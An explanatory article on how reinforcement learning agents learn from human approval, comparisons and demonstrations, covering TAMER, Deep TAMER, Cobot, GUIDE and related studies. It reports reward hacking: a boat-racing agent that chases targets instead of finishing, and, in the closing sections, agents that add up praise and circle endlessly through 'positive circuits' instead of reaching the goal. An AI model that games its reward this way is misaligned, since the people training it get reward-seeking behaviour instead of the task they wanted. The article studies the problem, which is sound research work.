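# Human teaching signals in reinforcement learning: sparse teaching and learning from human feedback

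## What is a human teaching signal, and why would a learning agent need one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. A programmer usually writes the rule that produces the score, but for about 25 years researchers have also let people provide the score themselves, or provide information from which the agent can work it out. Such input is called a human teaching signal, and the person who gives it is called the trainer. Examples include pressing a button for "good", saying "no", and choosing between two video clips.

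Two methods are central to the field. TAMER, which Knox and Stone presented in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), learns from a trainer's approval and disapproval as the trainer watches. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), presents a method that learns from a person's occasional comparisons between clips. Both methods face the problem of sparse teaching, in which an agent may need millions of steps to learn a task but a person can comment on very few of them.

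### A task on nine squares

In a simple example, an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid, and its goal is the top right corner. At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it was. The square it occupies is the state, and the move is the action. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state.

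*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) describes the simplest reward for such a grid as −1 for each time step and 1 for reaching the goal. If the last move earns 1 and every other move earns −1, the shortest route, which takes four moves, earns −1, −1, −1 and 1. These numbers are an environment reward because a programmed rule sets them.

The return is the sum of those rewards, usually with later ones counted for less according to a discount factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9, the shortest route has a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729, or about −1.98. With a factor of 0, the agent is myopic and counts only the next reward. Every move from the starting square then looks equally bad, and the agent can tell a good move from a poor one only in the two squares beside the goal.

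An action value is the return the agent can expect if it takes a certain action now and follows a given policy afterwards. Suppose the policy is to take the shortest route. Moving right from the start then has a value of −1.98. Bumping into the left wall first wastes a move and delays the shortest route by one step, so its value is −1 + 0.9 × (−1.98), about −2.78.

The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the current policy's average in the same state. Under the shortest-route policy, moving right has an advantage of 0, because the policy already does equally well, and bumping the wall has an advantage of −0.80. If a clumsier policy moves right half the time and bumps the wall the other half in the starting square, its average there is about −2.71, and moving right has an advantage of 0.73. The value of moving right is the same under both policies, but its advantage is higher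 under the clumsier one because that policy's average is lower.

The agent knows none of these figures at the start and has to estimate them from experience. This is harder if there is no small penalty for each step and the only reward comes from reaching the goal. An untrained agent might wander for thirty moves before its first reward, and that single number doesn't show which moves helped. Working out which ones did is called credit assignment. With nine squares, the agent can do this in a few hundred repetitions.

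### Where programmed rewards run out

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and there is no obvious formula for telling a clean table from a dirty one using pixels and joint angles.

A designer can fall back on a simpler rule that roughly tracks the goal, but the agent will maximise the reward from that rule, even when this doesn't serve the goal. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe an agent that drove a boat in a race. Targets along the track earned reward, and the agent learned to go after them instead of heading for the finish. Researchers call this reward hacking. In practice, designers write a reward, watch how the agent behaves, and then revise the reward.

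Other rewards are easy to write but hard for an agent to reach. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) uses the standard example of checkers, where the reward can be 0 until the game ends. According to the paper, agents that start with no knowledge often need hundreds to hundreds of thousands of trials. Faster processors do not help a robot much, since it cannot gather experience faster than its body moves. A robotic car, for example, cannot make a thousand attempts at a mountain road.

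A person who watches the agent can speed up learning because a person can see ahead. A trainer who knows checkers can object to a bad move immediately, before the agent loses a piece. The objection reflects a forecast that the agent would otherwise have to learn to make from many finished games. Knox and colleagues offered this as a conjecture about trainers, which they had not tested experimentally, and much of the later research depends on how far it holds.

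### What a person can give, and what it takes

Evaluative feedback is the simplest signal, a positive or negative number with which the trainer rates the agent's recent behaviour. Knox and Stone describe the resulting learning problem. The agent observes states, chooses actions, and occasionally receives a number that correlates with the trainer's opinion of what it has just done. It must use this information to find the best policy by a standard that the trainer understands but the agent cannot measure.

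The trainer does not have to explain what went wrong. In *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) stress that the trainer has to judge the task accurately but does not have to be good at performing it. They cite an experiment with Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER, in which the agent outperformed its own trainers at the task. But evaluative feedback requires someone to watch the agent attentively as it acts.

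To give a comparison, the trainer looks at two segments, short stretches of the agent's behaviour, and picks the better one. The trainer doesn't have to keep a numerical scale consistent over time, and Christiano and colleagues found that in some tasks people gave comparisons more easily than scores. Comparisons also suit agents whose bodies are unlike ours. Zhang and colleagues point out that a person can hardly tell whether a single action by a many-jointed simulated robot was good. It is much easier to judge which of two clips shows the better walk.

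A demonstration requires far more of the teacher. Knox and colleagues describe ALVINN, a neural-network car from the late 1980s. A person drove while the system recorded camera images and the position of the steering wheel, and the network learned to produce the steering from the images. Other agents use such recordings to infer a reward function that would explain the person's choices, then train on that function. In both cases, somebody must be able to do the task. Some robots have too many motors to operate with simple controls, and some tasks, such as flying a helicopter, require an expert. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the burden to what it calls generative processing, in which the person has to imagine a good course of action and then show or describe it.

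With a correction, the trainer only has to fix the part that went wrong. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as an improved version of something the agent has just done. For instance, the trainer can push a robot into the right position or specify a better action.

Advice takes the form of a rule that specifies which action to take under a given condition. It carries a lot of information, but Knox and Stone wrote in 2009 that many advice-taking agents required the person to write the rule in a scripting or programming language. Language models have since lowered that barrier. Another of Knox and Stone's objections has held up better. A trainer often knows that the agent did badly but cannot say why, and so can give criticism but not advice.

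Judging takes less effort than demonstrating, and in theory it can also teach the agent more. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can narrow down the trainer's reward function further than demonstrations or corrections can. A demonstration shows only that one course of behaviour is at least as good as the others from the same starting point, and corrections are also limited to courses that share a starting point. With comparisons, the trainer can judge any two courses against each other, even if they began at different points.

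However, the result concerns what the whole set of possible comparisons would reveal, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the trainer makes no mistakes. A single comparison gives the agent one inequality, while a good demonstration gives it an inequality against every alternative from the same starting point. When the agent gets only a few signals, a demonstration may well be more useful, if anyone can provide it.

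### Sparse rewards and sparse trainers

In this literature, "sparse" describes both environment rewards that are zero on most steps, as in checkers, and human feedback that covers few of the agent's steps. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, trainers gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

Confusingly, some researchers treat human feedback as the solution to sparse rewards. In *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork*, Alkoby, Rath and Stone (2018) contrast the reward in chess, which is sparse and delayed, with a human signal, which "is not sparse and is only trivially delayed". They acknowledge that human feedback has other flaws, because people misjudge and get tired.

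Human feedback can be described as dense compared with the result of a chess game and sparse compared with the number of actions the agent takes. Both descriptions can be true because the delay between an action and the signal about it is separate from the share of actions that get a signal. A trainer might comment on only one move in twenty, but each comment comes within a second or so of the move and reflects where the move is likely to lead. The result of a chess game also arrives after only a tiny share of the moves, but it may be due to a blunder forty moves earlier.

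The "dense" description also assumes a trainer who watches live and keeps responding. It fits comparisons poorly, because the trainer sees the clips afterward and gives one answer that covers all the actions in them.

### Shaping, from a pigeon to a robot dog

"Shaping" has two meanings as well. The older one comes from animal training. Peterson, in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, traces it to a day in 1943 when the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two students taught a pigeon to bowl on the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis. They used successive approximations, in which the trainer rewards a rough attempt, then only a better one, and so on until the animal performs the full behaviour. The term first appeared in print in a 1951 article by Skinner, which also described the clicker. A trainer pairs the click with food until the sound alone marks the right behaviour.

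*LOOK* magazine doubted that training an animal was so easy, so it brought Skinner a young Dalmatian and asked him to teach it to run up a wall. Skinner used the photographer's flash as the clicker and followed each flash with a cube of beef. He required higher and higher jumps, measured against stripes on the wall, and the training took twenty minutes. Peterson adds that Dalmatians are keen jumpers, which may have helped.

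In reinforcement learning, "shaping" more often means adding a term to a programmed reward so that the agent learns faster, which doesn't require a person. Knox and Stone use the word as animal trainers do, and their agent keeps the trainer's signal separate from the environment reward.

Roboticists borrowed the animal training technique directly. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) describes a mobile robot that learned several tasks by successive approximations. In *Robotic clicker training* (2002), Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues applied the clicker method to an enhanced AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot pet. *Integrated learning for interactive synthetic characters* describes the same method applied to an animated dog.

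The patent *Training of autonomous robots* describes the AIBO version. The robot had many built-in behaviours, some of which it almost never performed. With an earlier prototype, the trainer had to wait for the robot to perform the right behaviour by chance and then name it, which took too long. In the clicker version, the spoken word "good" replaced the click, and "Bravo" or a pat on the head replaced the treat. After each "good", the robot tried behaviours close to the last one. To teach it to dig, the trainer said "good" when it sat down, said nothing when it pushed with both front legs, said "good" again when it lifted its left front paw as if to wave, and said "Bravo" when it dug.

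The trainer then added a command word, which raised a small credit-assignment problem because the word might refer to the digging alone or to the whole sequence of sitting, waving and digging. On hearing the command, the robot performed the full sequence. If the trainer didn't say "Bravo", it tried shorter versions until one earned praise. It is hard to say how well this worked, since Knox and Stone note that neither the robot dog nor the animated one came with an explicit measure of performance.

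### Cobot and its 254 trainers

Cobot was a chat program in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world where people talk to one another and type verbs to act out gestures. It began to learn from rewards in 2000. As Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report in *Cobot*, it chose one of nine actions every few minutes. It could stay silent, bring up a topic in one of four ways, start either of two kinds of "roll call" (a local word game in which users say they share a sentiment), remark on the mood of the room, or introduce two users to each other. Anyone could type a command to reward or punish it, and it also counted a hug as mild praise and a spank as mild punishment. Users wanted different things, so Cobot learned each user's preferences separately and mixed the policies of whoever was present.

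Over five months, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users. At most about one action in twenty drew a response. Most users soon lost interest, and 218 of them gave 20 signals or fewer. The learned policy stayed close to random choice for the vast majority of users.

A few users kept giving signals. User M gave 594, and the policy Cobot learned for M chose roll calls with probability 0.99. User S gave only 69, yet the policy for S chose remarks about the room with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 under random choice. When M entered the room, Cobot's actual behaviour shifted towards M's preferences.

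Meanwhile the average reward, the usual measure of success in reinforcement learning, went down. Isbell and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that users tired of things they had once enjoyed, which is plausible but, as the researchers concede, difficult to quantify. The second is that users whose preferences Cobot had learned saw no need to keep rewarding it. The evidence for this is better, since M and S both gave less and less feedback while Cobot was learning to do what they liked.

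## How can an agent learn from approval and disapproval alone?

Cobot passed its users' rewards to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which handled them like any environment reward. An agent using TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) instead learns to predict how much the trainer will approve of each action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. Knox and Stone (2008) tried this on Tetris, and a year later they extended it to tasks in which the agent acts several times a second.

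The agent gets no environment reward. A trainer watches it on a screen and presses "p" for positive feedback or "n" for negative. In Tetris, the trainer can press a key several times for emphasis. The trainers knew that the game's score was the number of lines cleared, and they tried to raise it. Knox and Stone used the score to measure the results, but the agent never received it, so a trainer could have taught the agent to lose as fast as possible.

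### Two assumptions about the trainer

TAMER assumes that an attentive trainer already takes an action's long-term effects into account, and that the trainer's feedback comes soon after the action. For example, if the agent drops a Tetris piece so that it covers an empty square, the damage may only show up many pieces later, but a person who knows the game can object at once.

If both hold, each key press labels something the agent has just done, so the agent doesn't have to trace a reward back through its whole history. Knox and Stone write H(s, a) for the signal the trainer would give to action a in state s. The agent can't see this function, so it builds an estimate, Ĥ(s, a), from the key presses it has received. Fitting a function to labelled examples is supervised learning, which is usually much easier than reinforcement learning. The agent's policy is then to take the action with the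 highest value of Ĥ.

The connection with ordinary reinforcement learning is close. Sarsa, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q of each action value and corrects it after every step by an error:

error = r + γ × Q(next state, next action) − Q(state, action)

Here r is the environment reward and γ is the discount factor. If a programmer replaces r with the trainer's signal h, sets γ to 0 and writes Ĥ for Q, the error becomes h − Ĥ(state, action), which is TAMER's error. Knox and Stone published a recipe for converting a working Sarsa program this way. The recipe also includes turning off random exploration and skipping the update whenever h is 0.

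With γ at 0 the agent is myopic, and a myopic agent could not rank most moves in the nine-square grid from the environment reward alone. But a trainer who presses "p" for each move towards the goal and "n" for each move away gives a different signal for good and bad moves in every square. The trainer does the looking ahead, so the agent doesn't have to. (Later versions of TAMER do add up future approval, which raises problems of its own.)

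*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies TAMER as "reward replacement" because predicted approval takes the place of the task's reward.

### What happens at each step

The basic program repeats five operations at every time step:

1. The agent adds up the key presses since the last step to get a number, h.
2. If h is not 0, the agent subtracts the approval it had predicted for its last action from h and adjusts the model to shrink the difference.
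3. It observes the new state.
4. It computes Ĥ for every available action and picks the highest.
5. It stores a numerical description of the state and the action, takes the action, and waits for the next step.

In Tetris, an action is the final placement of a falling piece. The 2008 version described the board with 22 numbers, including the height of each column, the height differences between neighbouring columns and the number of holes (empty squares with a block somewhere above them). The agent calculated how each possible placement would change these numbers, and its prediction was a weighted sum of the changes.

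If the agent makes a hole and the trainer presses "n", the update lowers the weights on holes and on whatever else increased. The agent then predicts less approval for any placement that would make a hole, even on boards it has never seen. A few dozen comments can therefore change behaviour in a game with an enormous number of possible boards, as long as the numbers in the description capture what the trainer cares about.

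The second operation skips the update when the trainer is silent. Knox and Stone do this because silence is ambiguous, since the trainer may have looked away or may have stopped because the agent is already good enough. If the program treated silence as a score of 0, the agent would slowly unlearn its lessons after a satisfied trainer walked away.

The fourth operation always picks the action with the highest prediction. Reinforcement learning agents normally take some random actions to discover options they have underrated, but Knox and Stone found that their agents didn't need to. Each time the agent makes a bad choice, the trainer presses "n" and the prediction for that choice drops, until another action has the highest prediction. In effect, the trainer directs the exploration. This fails if there is a good action the trainer doesn't know about, because a trainer satisfied with a decent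 action has no reason to push the agent away from it.

Trainers may also raise their standards as the agent improves, so a placement they praised in the first game gets no praise in the third. Knox and Stone expected this but had not tested it. They chose a learning method that makes a small adjustment after each comment, so recent comments can override old ones.

### Which action did the trainer mean?

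A Tetris agent takes more than a second to place each piece, and trainers were told to comment on a piece while the next one was falling, so the program could match each comment to its placement. Many tasks require faster decisions. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car sits in a valley between two steep hills and has to reach the top of one. Its engine is too weak to climb directly, so it must rock back and forth to build up speed. In Knox and Stone's version, the agent chose about every 0.15 seconds whether to accelerate left, right or not at all. People need at least 0.2 seconds to react, so by the time a trainer presses a key, the agent has already chosen another action.

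Knox and Stone handle this with probabilities. They assume that each signal refers to a single step, and they choose a probability density f(x) for the delay x between that step and the key press. The credit for a step is the probability that the trainer meant it. If the step began t₁ seconds before the key press and ended t₀ seconds before it, the credit is the area under f between those times:

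credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = t₀ to x = t₁

The credits of all the recent steps add up to 1.

For Mountain Car they assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely and that no other delay was possible. The interval is 0.4 seconds long, so the density inside it is 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 per second. If a signal arrives just as one step ends and the next begins, the last four steps get these credits:

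| Step | Time before the signal | Part between 0.2 and 0.6 s | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 0.15 s | none | 0 |
| Second latest | 0.15 to 0.30 s | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| Third latest | 0.30 to 0.45 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| Fourth latest | 0.45 to 0.60 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The latest step gets nothing because nobody could have reacted to it yet.

The agent then updates its weights. The real Mountain Car agent described the car's position and speed with overlapping bell curves, but two features are enough to show the arithmetic. One feature is 1 when the car accelerates left and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same for right. Both weights start at 0. The car accelerates left for two steps and then right for two steps, and the trainer presses "p", which counts as +1.

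The agent first takes a credit-weighted average of the features. "Left" gets 0.375 + 0.375 = 0.75, and "right" gets 0.25 + 0 = 0.25. The predicted signal is 0 × 0.75 + 0 × 0.25 = 0, so the error is 1 − 0 = 1. Each weight then changes by the step size times the error times the averaged feature. With a step size of 0.01, which Knox and Stone recommend as an upper limit, the weight for left becomes 0.0075 and the weight for right becomes 0.0025, so the agent now predicts a higher signal for left than for right.

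Both numbers are far below the +1 that the trainer gave, and with so few comments they may never get close. This does no harm because the agent uses the predictions only to rank actions. If Ĥ ranks the actions in the same order as H, the two functions produce the same policy. The real problem is that accelerating right also received some praise that the trainer probably didn't intend, and the agent depends on later comments to correct this.

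*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes another way to use the credits. For each action, the agent adds up all the signals that might refer to it, each multiplied by its credit, and uses the total as the action's label. The paper also points out that researchers have hardly studied which delay distribution works best.

### The first trainers

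Nine people trained Tetris agents, five who knew a lot about artificial intelligence and four with no background in computer science. They practised first. The instructions advised them to criticise more and praise less if the agent wasn't doing what they wanted, then praise it heavily once it did. The AI researchers were also competing for a prize, a choice of Russian vodka or dinner.

By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for other programs that had learned Tetris:

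| Method | Lines at game 3 | Lines at peak | Games to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| RRL-KBR (learns values) | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration (learns values) | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm (searches policies) | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method (searches policies) | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The last two methods use policy search, which tries out many policies and keeps changing the best ones without predicting rewards. They learned nothing in the first hundred games or more, but they ended up thousands of times better than TAMER.

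The comparison at game 3 somewhat favors TAMER, because the other programs' designers mostly aimed for high peak performance. RRL-KBR's designers had built a version that cleared about 42 lines in its third game, but they rejected it because by the fifth game it had lost what it had learned. TAMER did not show this loss, though the evidence comes mainly from an agent that one of the researchers trained, since most of the volunteers stopped too early to tell.

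The amount of feedback per game rose until the third game and then fell sharply. By the end of the fifth, most trainers had quit because they thought they had trained their agents as well as they could. One agent later cleared 809 lines in a single game, but this was because it got lucky with the pieces.

It isn't clear why the agents stopped improving at such a low level. Some of the far better programs used the same description of the board and the same kind of weighted sum, so some set of weights produces excellent play. Knox and Stone suspected the learning method, because other programs that make small corrections of a fixed step size after each move also do badly at Tetris. They also suggested that a weighted sum may be good enough to express a strong policy but too crude to predict a person's approval. Neither explanation involves the trainers, but people can't teach an agent to improve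 if they can't see how it could.

In Mountain Car, nineteen people each trained three TAMER agents, with twenty attempts at the hill per agent. The first agent was practice. Knox and Stone compared the other two with a pair of Sarsa agents that learned from an environment reward of −1 per step. They had used fifty or more rounds of adjustment to tune one Sarsa agent to do well over the first 3 attempts and the other over the first 20. On average, the TAMER agents did better than the Sarsa agent tuned for 3 attempts throughout. They did better than the one tuned for 20 for about five attempts, after which the Sarsa agent caught up.

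The agents' performance depended on the trainer. Agents taught by the five best trainers consistently beat both Sarsa agents, while agents taught by the five worst did somewhat worse than the Sarsa agent tuned for 20 attempts. Programming skill did not seem to matter, since the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen, but four people are too few to be sure.

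The experiment's design encouraged the short delay that TAMER assumes. Knox and Stone told trainers in written instructions that the agent learns best from consistent signals given very shortly after the action, and had them first drive the car themselves until they knew a good strategy. They concluded that TAMER agents reach a good policy after very few attempts, but that well-tuned agents that learn on their own perform better in the end. They later combined the trainer's feedback with the environment's reward.

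A much larger experiment shows how often trainers are inattentive. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), families and groups of friends spent up to 15 minutes training TAMER agents to play Super Mario. The researchers kept data from 498 participants and discarded data from 63. Ten of those dropped out for reasons such as a missing parental consent form or a bad internet connection. The other 53, nearly one in ten of all participants, misunderstood the instructions, alternated randomly between praise and criticism when they got stuck, or interrupted their relatives.

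### Deep TAMER: learning from the screen

The early TAMER agents needed a person to choose the features, such as the number of holes in Tetris. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) wanted an agent that could learn from the screen image instead. They used the Atari game Bowling, where the player moves the bowler up or down, releases the ball, and can make it spin once on its way to the pins. The agent's state was the last two images, each 160 by 160 pixels, or 51,200 numbers in all. A weighted sum of pixels can't predict a trainer's opinion well, because a pixel's meaning depends on the pixels around it.

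Deep TAMER replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. A network that reads images has tens of thousands of adjustable parameters, far more than a person could train by pressing keys for 15 minutes. So Warnell and colleagues trained most of it in advance, without a human trainer. They collected images from an agent playing at random and used them to train an autoencoder. This is a pair of networks in which the first compresses an image, here from 51,200 numbers to 100, and the second tries to rebuild it. To make a good reconstruction possible, the first network has to keep the information that distinguishes one screen from another.

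Warnell and colleagues then froze this network and put a small one after it to learn from the trainer. The small network had two layers of 16 units and one output for each of the four possible actions.

Deep TAMER also uses each signal more than once. The original TAMER agent discards a signal after one update, whereas Deep TAMER stores every signal, together with the steps it might refer to, and makes another update from this store every 10 steps. New signals arrived about once every 25 steps, so in 100 steps the network got around four updates from new signals and ten from stored ones. Deep reinforcement learning agents commonly keep a similar store of experience to make learning more stable, but Deep TAMER uses its store to make up for the shortage of feedback.

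The rule for delayed signals changed as well. In the Mountain Car example, TAMER compares the trainer's +1 with a weighted average of its predictions. If it predicted 1.33 for accelerating left and 0 for accelerating right, the average would be 1 and the agent would change nothing. Deep TAMER compares the signal with each step's prediction separately, and multiplies the squared error by the step's credit:

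loss = credit × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

It would therefore also pull the prediction for right towards +1, but less strongly. Warnell and colleagues thought this closer to what trainers mean, since a person who presses a key is usually judging one action. The drawback is that neighbouring actions share the praise until other feedback distinguishes them.

The assumed delay between a step and the trainer's comment on it ranged from 0.2 to 4 seconds. At 20 steps a second, that window contains 76 steps. Trainers pressed a key to comment on only about 4% of steps, but if the comments were evenly spread, each step would fall within the windows of about three comments, so hardly any step would go without a label.

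Nine people trained Deep TAMER agents. Each first played two games of Bowling, then practised training for 10 minutes, then trained a fresh agent for 15 minutes, giving on the order of 1,000 signals. After 7 minutes, the agents' average score was higher than the trainers' own. After 15 minutes, it was also higher than a professional game tester's score, which is a better benchmark because the trainers had played only two games. Six of the nine people trained an agent that could beat them.

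Another nine people trained the original TAMER on the same images, and their agents learned nothing useful. Two deep reinforcement learning programs also learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes. Such programs did badly at Bowling even after days of training, scoring between 35 and 70 out of a possible 270, probably because the environment reward is sparse. Warnell and colleagues picked the game for this reason, so the result is weak evidence about tasks in which the environment reward works well.

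A smaller experiment in the same study fits poorly with TAMER's assumptions. Warnell and colleagues tried a second delay distribution, suggested by Knox and Stone, that puts most of the credit on the last second. It worked less well than the first, wider one. The trainers waited to see how many pins fell before pressing a key, usually 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. The second distribution gives actions that old only around 1% of the credit, while the first gives them more than half.

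So the trainers were mostly reporting the outcome of a throw, whereas under the first assumption they would have been forecasting its effects. The agent could still learn because the outcome came within 4 seconds, and a longer window covered that delay. In a task where results take minutes, a TAMER agent would be unable to tell which actions the feedback was about if trainers waited for the results.

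### Newer agents and fifty trainers

TAMER is still in use, partly as a research tool. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), for instance, uses it to study whether a robot's appearance makes people's feedback too positive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the methods behind today's language models, also counts TAMER among the first papers to take a similar approach, because its agent learns a model of human scores and bases its policy on that model.

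Deep TAMER compares its predictions for every action, so it needs a short list of actions. A steering wheel has no such list because it can turn to any angle. *CREW* (2024) presents a version for continuous actions, in which one network predicts the trainer's feedback and a second learns to produce the action that the first rates highest. Fifty volunteers each trained agents with it for 30 minutes.

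In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) tested a stronger competitor against this version, again with 50 trainers. Instead of pressing keys, a GUIDE trainer moves the mouse over a window to give a continuous score between −1 and 1 at every step. This simplifies credit assignment, because the program can shift the whole stream of scores back by a fixed delay. From trials on themselves, the researchers estimated a delay of 2 seconds for a bowling game and 1 second for two maze games, one where the agent looked for a treasure and one where it chased an opponent.

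GUIDE also differs from TAMER in that it treats the trainer's score as a reward, adds it to the environment reward, and uses a discount factor of 0.99, so the agent gives weight to rewards far in the future.

After 10 minutes of human feedback, a learned model replaced the trainer for another 10. In the maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than the same learning algorithm's without a trainer, and up to 50% higher than continuous Deep TAMER's. Averaged over all 50 trainers, it led continuous Deep TAMER by as much as 40 points. These are best cases, but they suggest that the agents learned less about mazes from approval alone than from the sparse environment reward. The results don't show that continuous scores are better than key presses, because GUIDE also had the environment reward and Deep TAMER did not.

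In the bowling game, all the methods did about equally well, including the ones without a trainer. This doesn't contradict the earlier Bowling result, because Zhang, Ji and colleagues had modified the game. Their agent made one decision per roll and immediately received the number of pins as a reward, so there was little credit assignment for a trainer to help with.

They also gave the trainers cognitive tests, such as mentally rotating shapes, and found that people with higher scores trained better agents. The strength of the relation is unclear, because they report a correlation coefficient of 7.522 and a correlation can't exceed 1.

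A continuous score carries more information than a choice between two keys, but people don't use a scale consistently. *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (2023) presents STEADY, a method that estimates how a trainer's positive and negative scores are distributed and rescales them. In a robot reaching task with non-expert trainers, agents learned better from the rescaled scores than from raw scores or a good-or-bad signal.

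*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) goes further and discards the scale. In recordings from the 50 GUIDE trainers, the same person often gave very different scores to nearly identical behaviour at different times. Ji and Chen think trainers reward any sign of trying at first and later expect results, as Knox and Stone had guessed in 2009. Lapses of attention could produce a similar pattern, and the recordings don't cleanly separate the two explanations.

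A trainer's standards can drift over 10 minutes but hardly change within 5 seconds, so one method limits the effect of drift by comparing only scores given at about the same time. The program takes 10 consecutive scores, which cover 5 seconds, and forms all 45 possible pairs. In each pair, it marks the behaviour with the higher score as better, or calls a tie if the scores differ by less than 5% of the scale. It then trains a reward model on these comparisons, and this model guides the agent after the trainer has left.

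This method beat GUIDE in all three games with the 15 trainers who had done best on the cognitive tests, but with all 50 it fell slightly behind GUIDE in the treasure hunt. Ji and Chen then had the reward models of all 50 trainers vote on each pair, and trained a new model on the share of votes. This version did best in every game. In the two maze games, its agents did better than agents that learned from a detailed reward written by experts.

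That is a strong result for untrained volunteers, but it took more than eight hours of feedback per maze game, with fifty people each giving 10 minutes of continuous scores. The agents had also learned from the environment reward while the trainers were present.

Some work from 2026 doesn't require people to give feedback deliberately. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* uses functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which measures blood oxygen in the brain with light, to read a person's reaction to a robot that fetches and places objects. In recordings from 21 people, using the brain signal to adjust the action values helped the robot learn, but adding it to the reward made little or no difference.

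Real robot arms also learn from sparse human input, though the input is usually more than approval. In *Human-Guided Online Reward Adaptation* (2026), a person intervenes only occasionally while the arm works, and the system turns these interventions into a continuous training signal for both the reward model and the policy. Across six manipulation tasks, the system needed 28.0% less human effort than strong competing methods.

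## What happens when an agent adds up praise as if it were reward?

A TAMER agent considers only the next signal it expects from its trainer, while most reinforcement learning agents add up rewards over many steps. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) tested adding up praise in the same way in six experiments. Agents that collected more praise often did worse at the task, and some went round in circles and never finished it.

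### A loop that pays better than the goal

Suppose an agent can either repeat a four-step loop any number of times or take a five-step path to the goal, which ends the attempt. On each pass through the loop, the trainer praises three steps (+1 each) and criticises the fourth (−1). On the path to the goal, the trainer praises all five steps.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the first lap of the loop is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 − 0.729 = 1.981. Each later lap starts four steps after the previous one, so it is worth 0.9⁴, or 0.6561, times as much. The laps total 1.981 ÷ (1 − 0.6561), or about 5.76. The path is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561, or about 4.10. An agent that maximises its return will therefore keep repeating the loop, even though the trainer liked every step of the path and disliked one in every four steps of the loop.

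| Discount factor | Loop | Path | Agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 1.94 | path |
| 0.9 | 5.76 | 4.10 | loop |
| 0.99 | 50.75 | 4.90 | loop |
| 1 | unlimited | 5 | loop |

The agent's choice changes at a discount factor of about 0.81. The trainer could try to make the loop less attractive than the last step by praising that step more strongly. With a factor of 0.9, the praise for that step would have to be more than about 3.5 instead of 1. With a factor of 0.99 it would have to be about 49, and with a factor of 1 no amount would be enough.

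Knox and Stone called such a loop a positive circuit in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012). Researchers who program rewards already knew about the danger. The reward of −1 per step in the nine-square grid avoids it, because every extra step lowers the agent's total reward. A trainer with two keys follows no such rule, and Knox and Stone suspected that most trainers would create positive circuits without noticing.

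Their reason was what they call reward positivity, people's tendency to praise more than they criticise. They went back to the records of 46 people who had taught TAMER agents to play Tetris or drive the Mountain Car. Forty-five had given more praise than criticism in total, and the other had given equal amounts. Good performance doesn't explain this, because eight of the Tetris trainers gave more praise than criticism to agents that couldn't clear ten lines a game.

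### Short-sighted by habit

Earlier systems had mostly avoided the problem because their designers used low discount factors. With programmed rewards, the factor is rarely below 0.9. Knox and Stone were the first to point out that work on human rewards tended to use lower factors, which they collected from earlier projects, some by email. Cobot had used 0.7, other systems had used 0.75 or 0.9, and TAMER, the extreme case, had used 0.

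One apparent exception, a prosthesis controller, used a discount factor of 0.99 with time steps of only 5 milliseconds. A reward one second away was therefore 200 steps away and counted for 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, of its full value. When each step lasts most of a second, as in Knox and Stone's own grid experiments, the same factor makes an agent give far more weight to rewards several seconds away.

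### Circles on the hill and in the maze

In the first of the six experiments, Knox and Stone reused the records of 19 people who had trained TAMER agents on Mountain Car. They fitted a reward model to each person's feedback, and a new agent then learned from the model's predictions as if they were environment reward. The agent had 4,000 attempts at the hill for each of 15 discount factors, and each attempt ended after 400 steps if the car hadn't reached the top.

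The final result was the worst possible for all 19 trainers' models with a discount factor of 1, and for 18 of them with a factor of 0.99. These agents had learned to collect reward, since for every trainer the agent with a factor of 1 collected more predicted praise per attempt than the agent with a factor of 0. Knox and Stone watched agents trained on five of the models, and each one kept repeating a circuit. The agents had driven well early in training, then quickly got worse.

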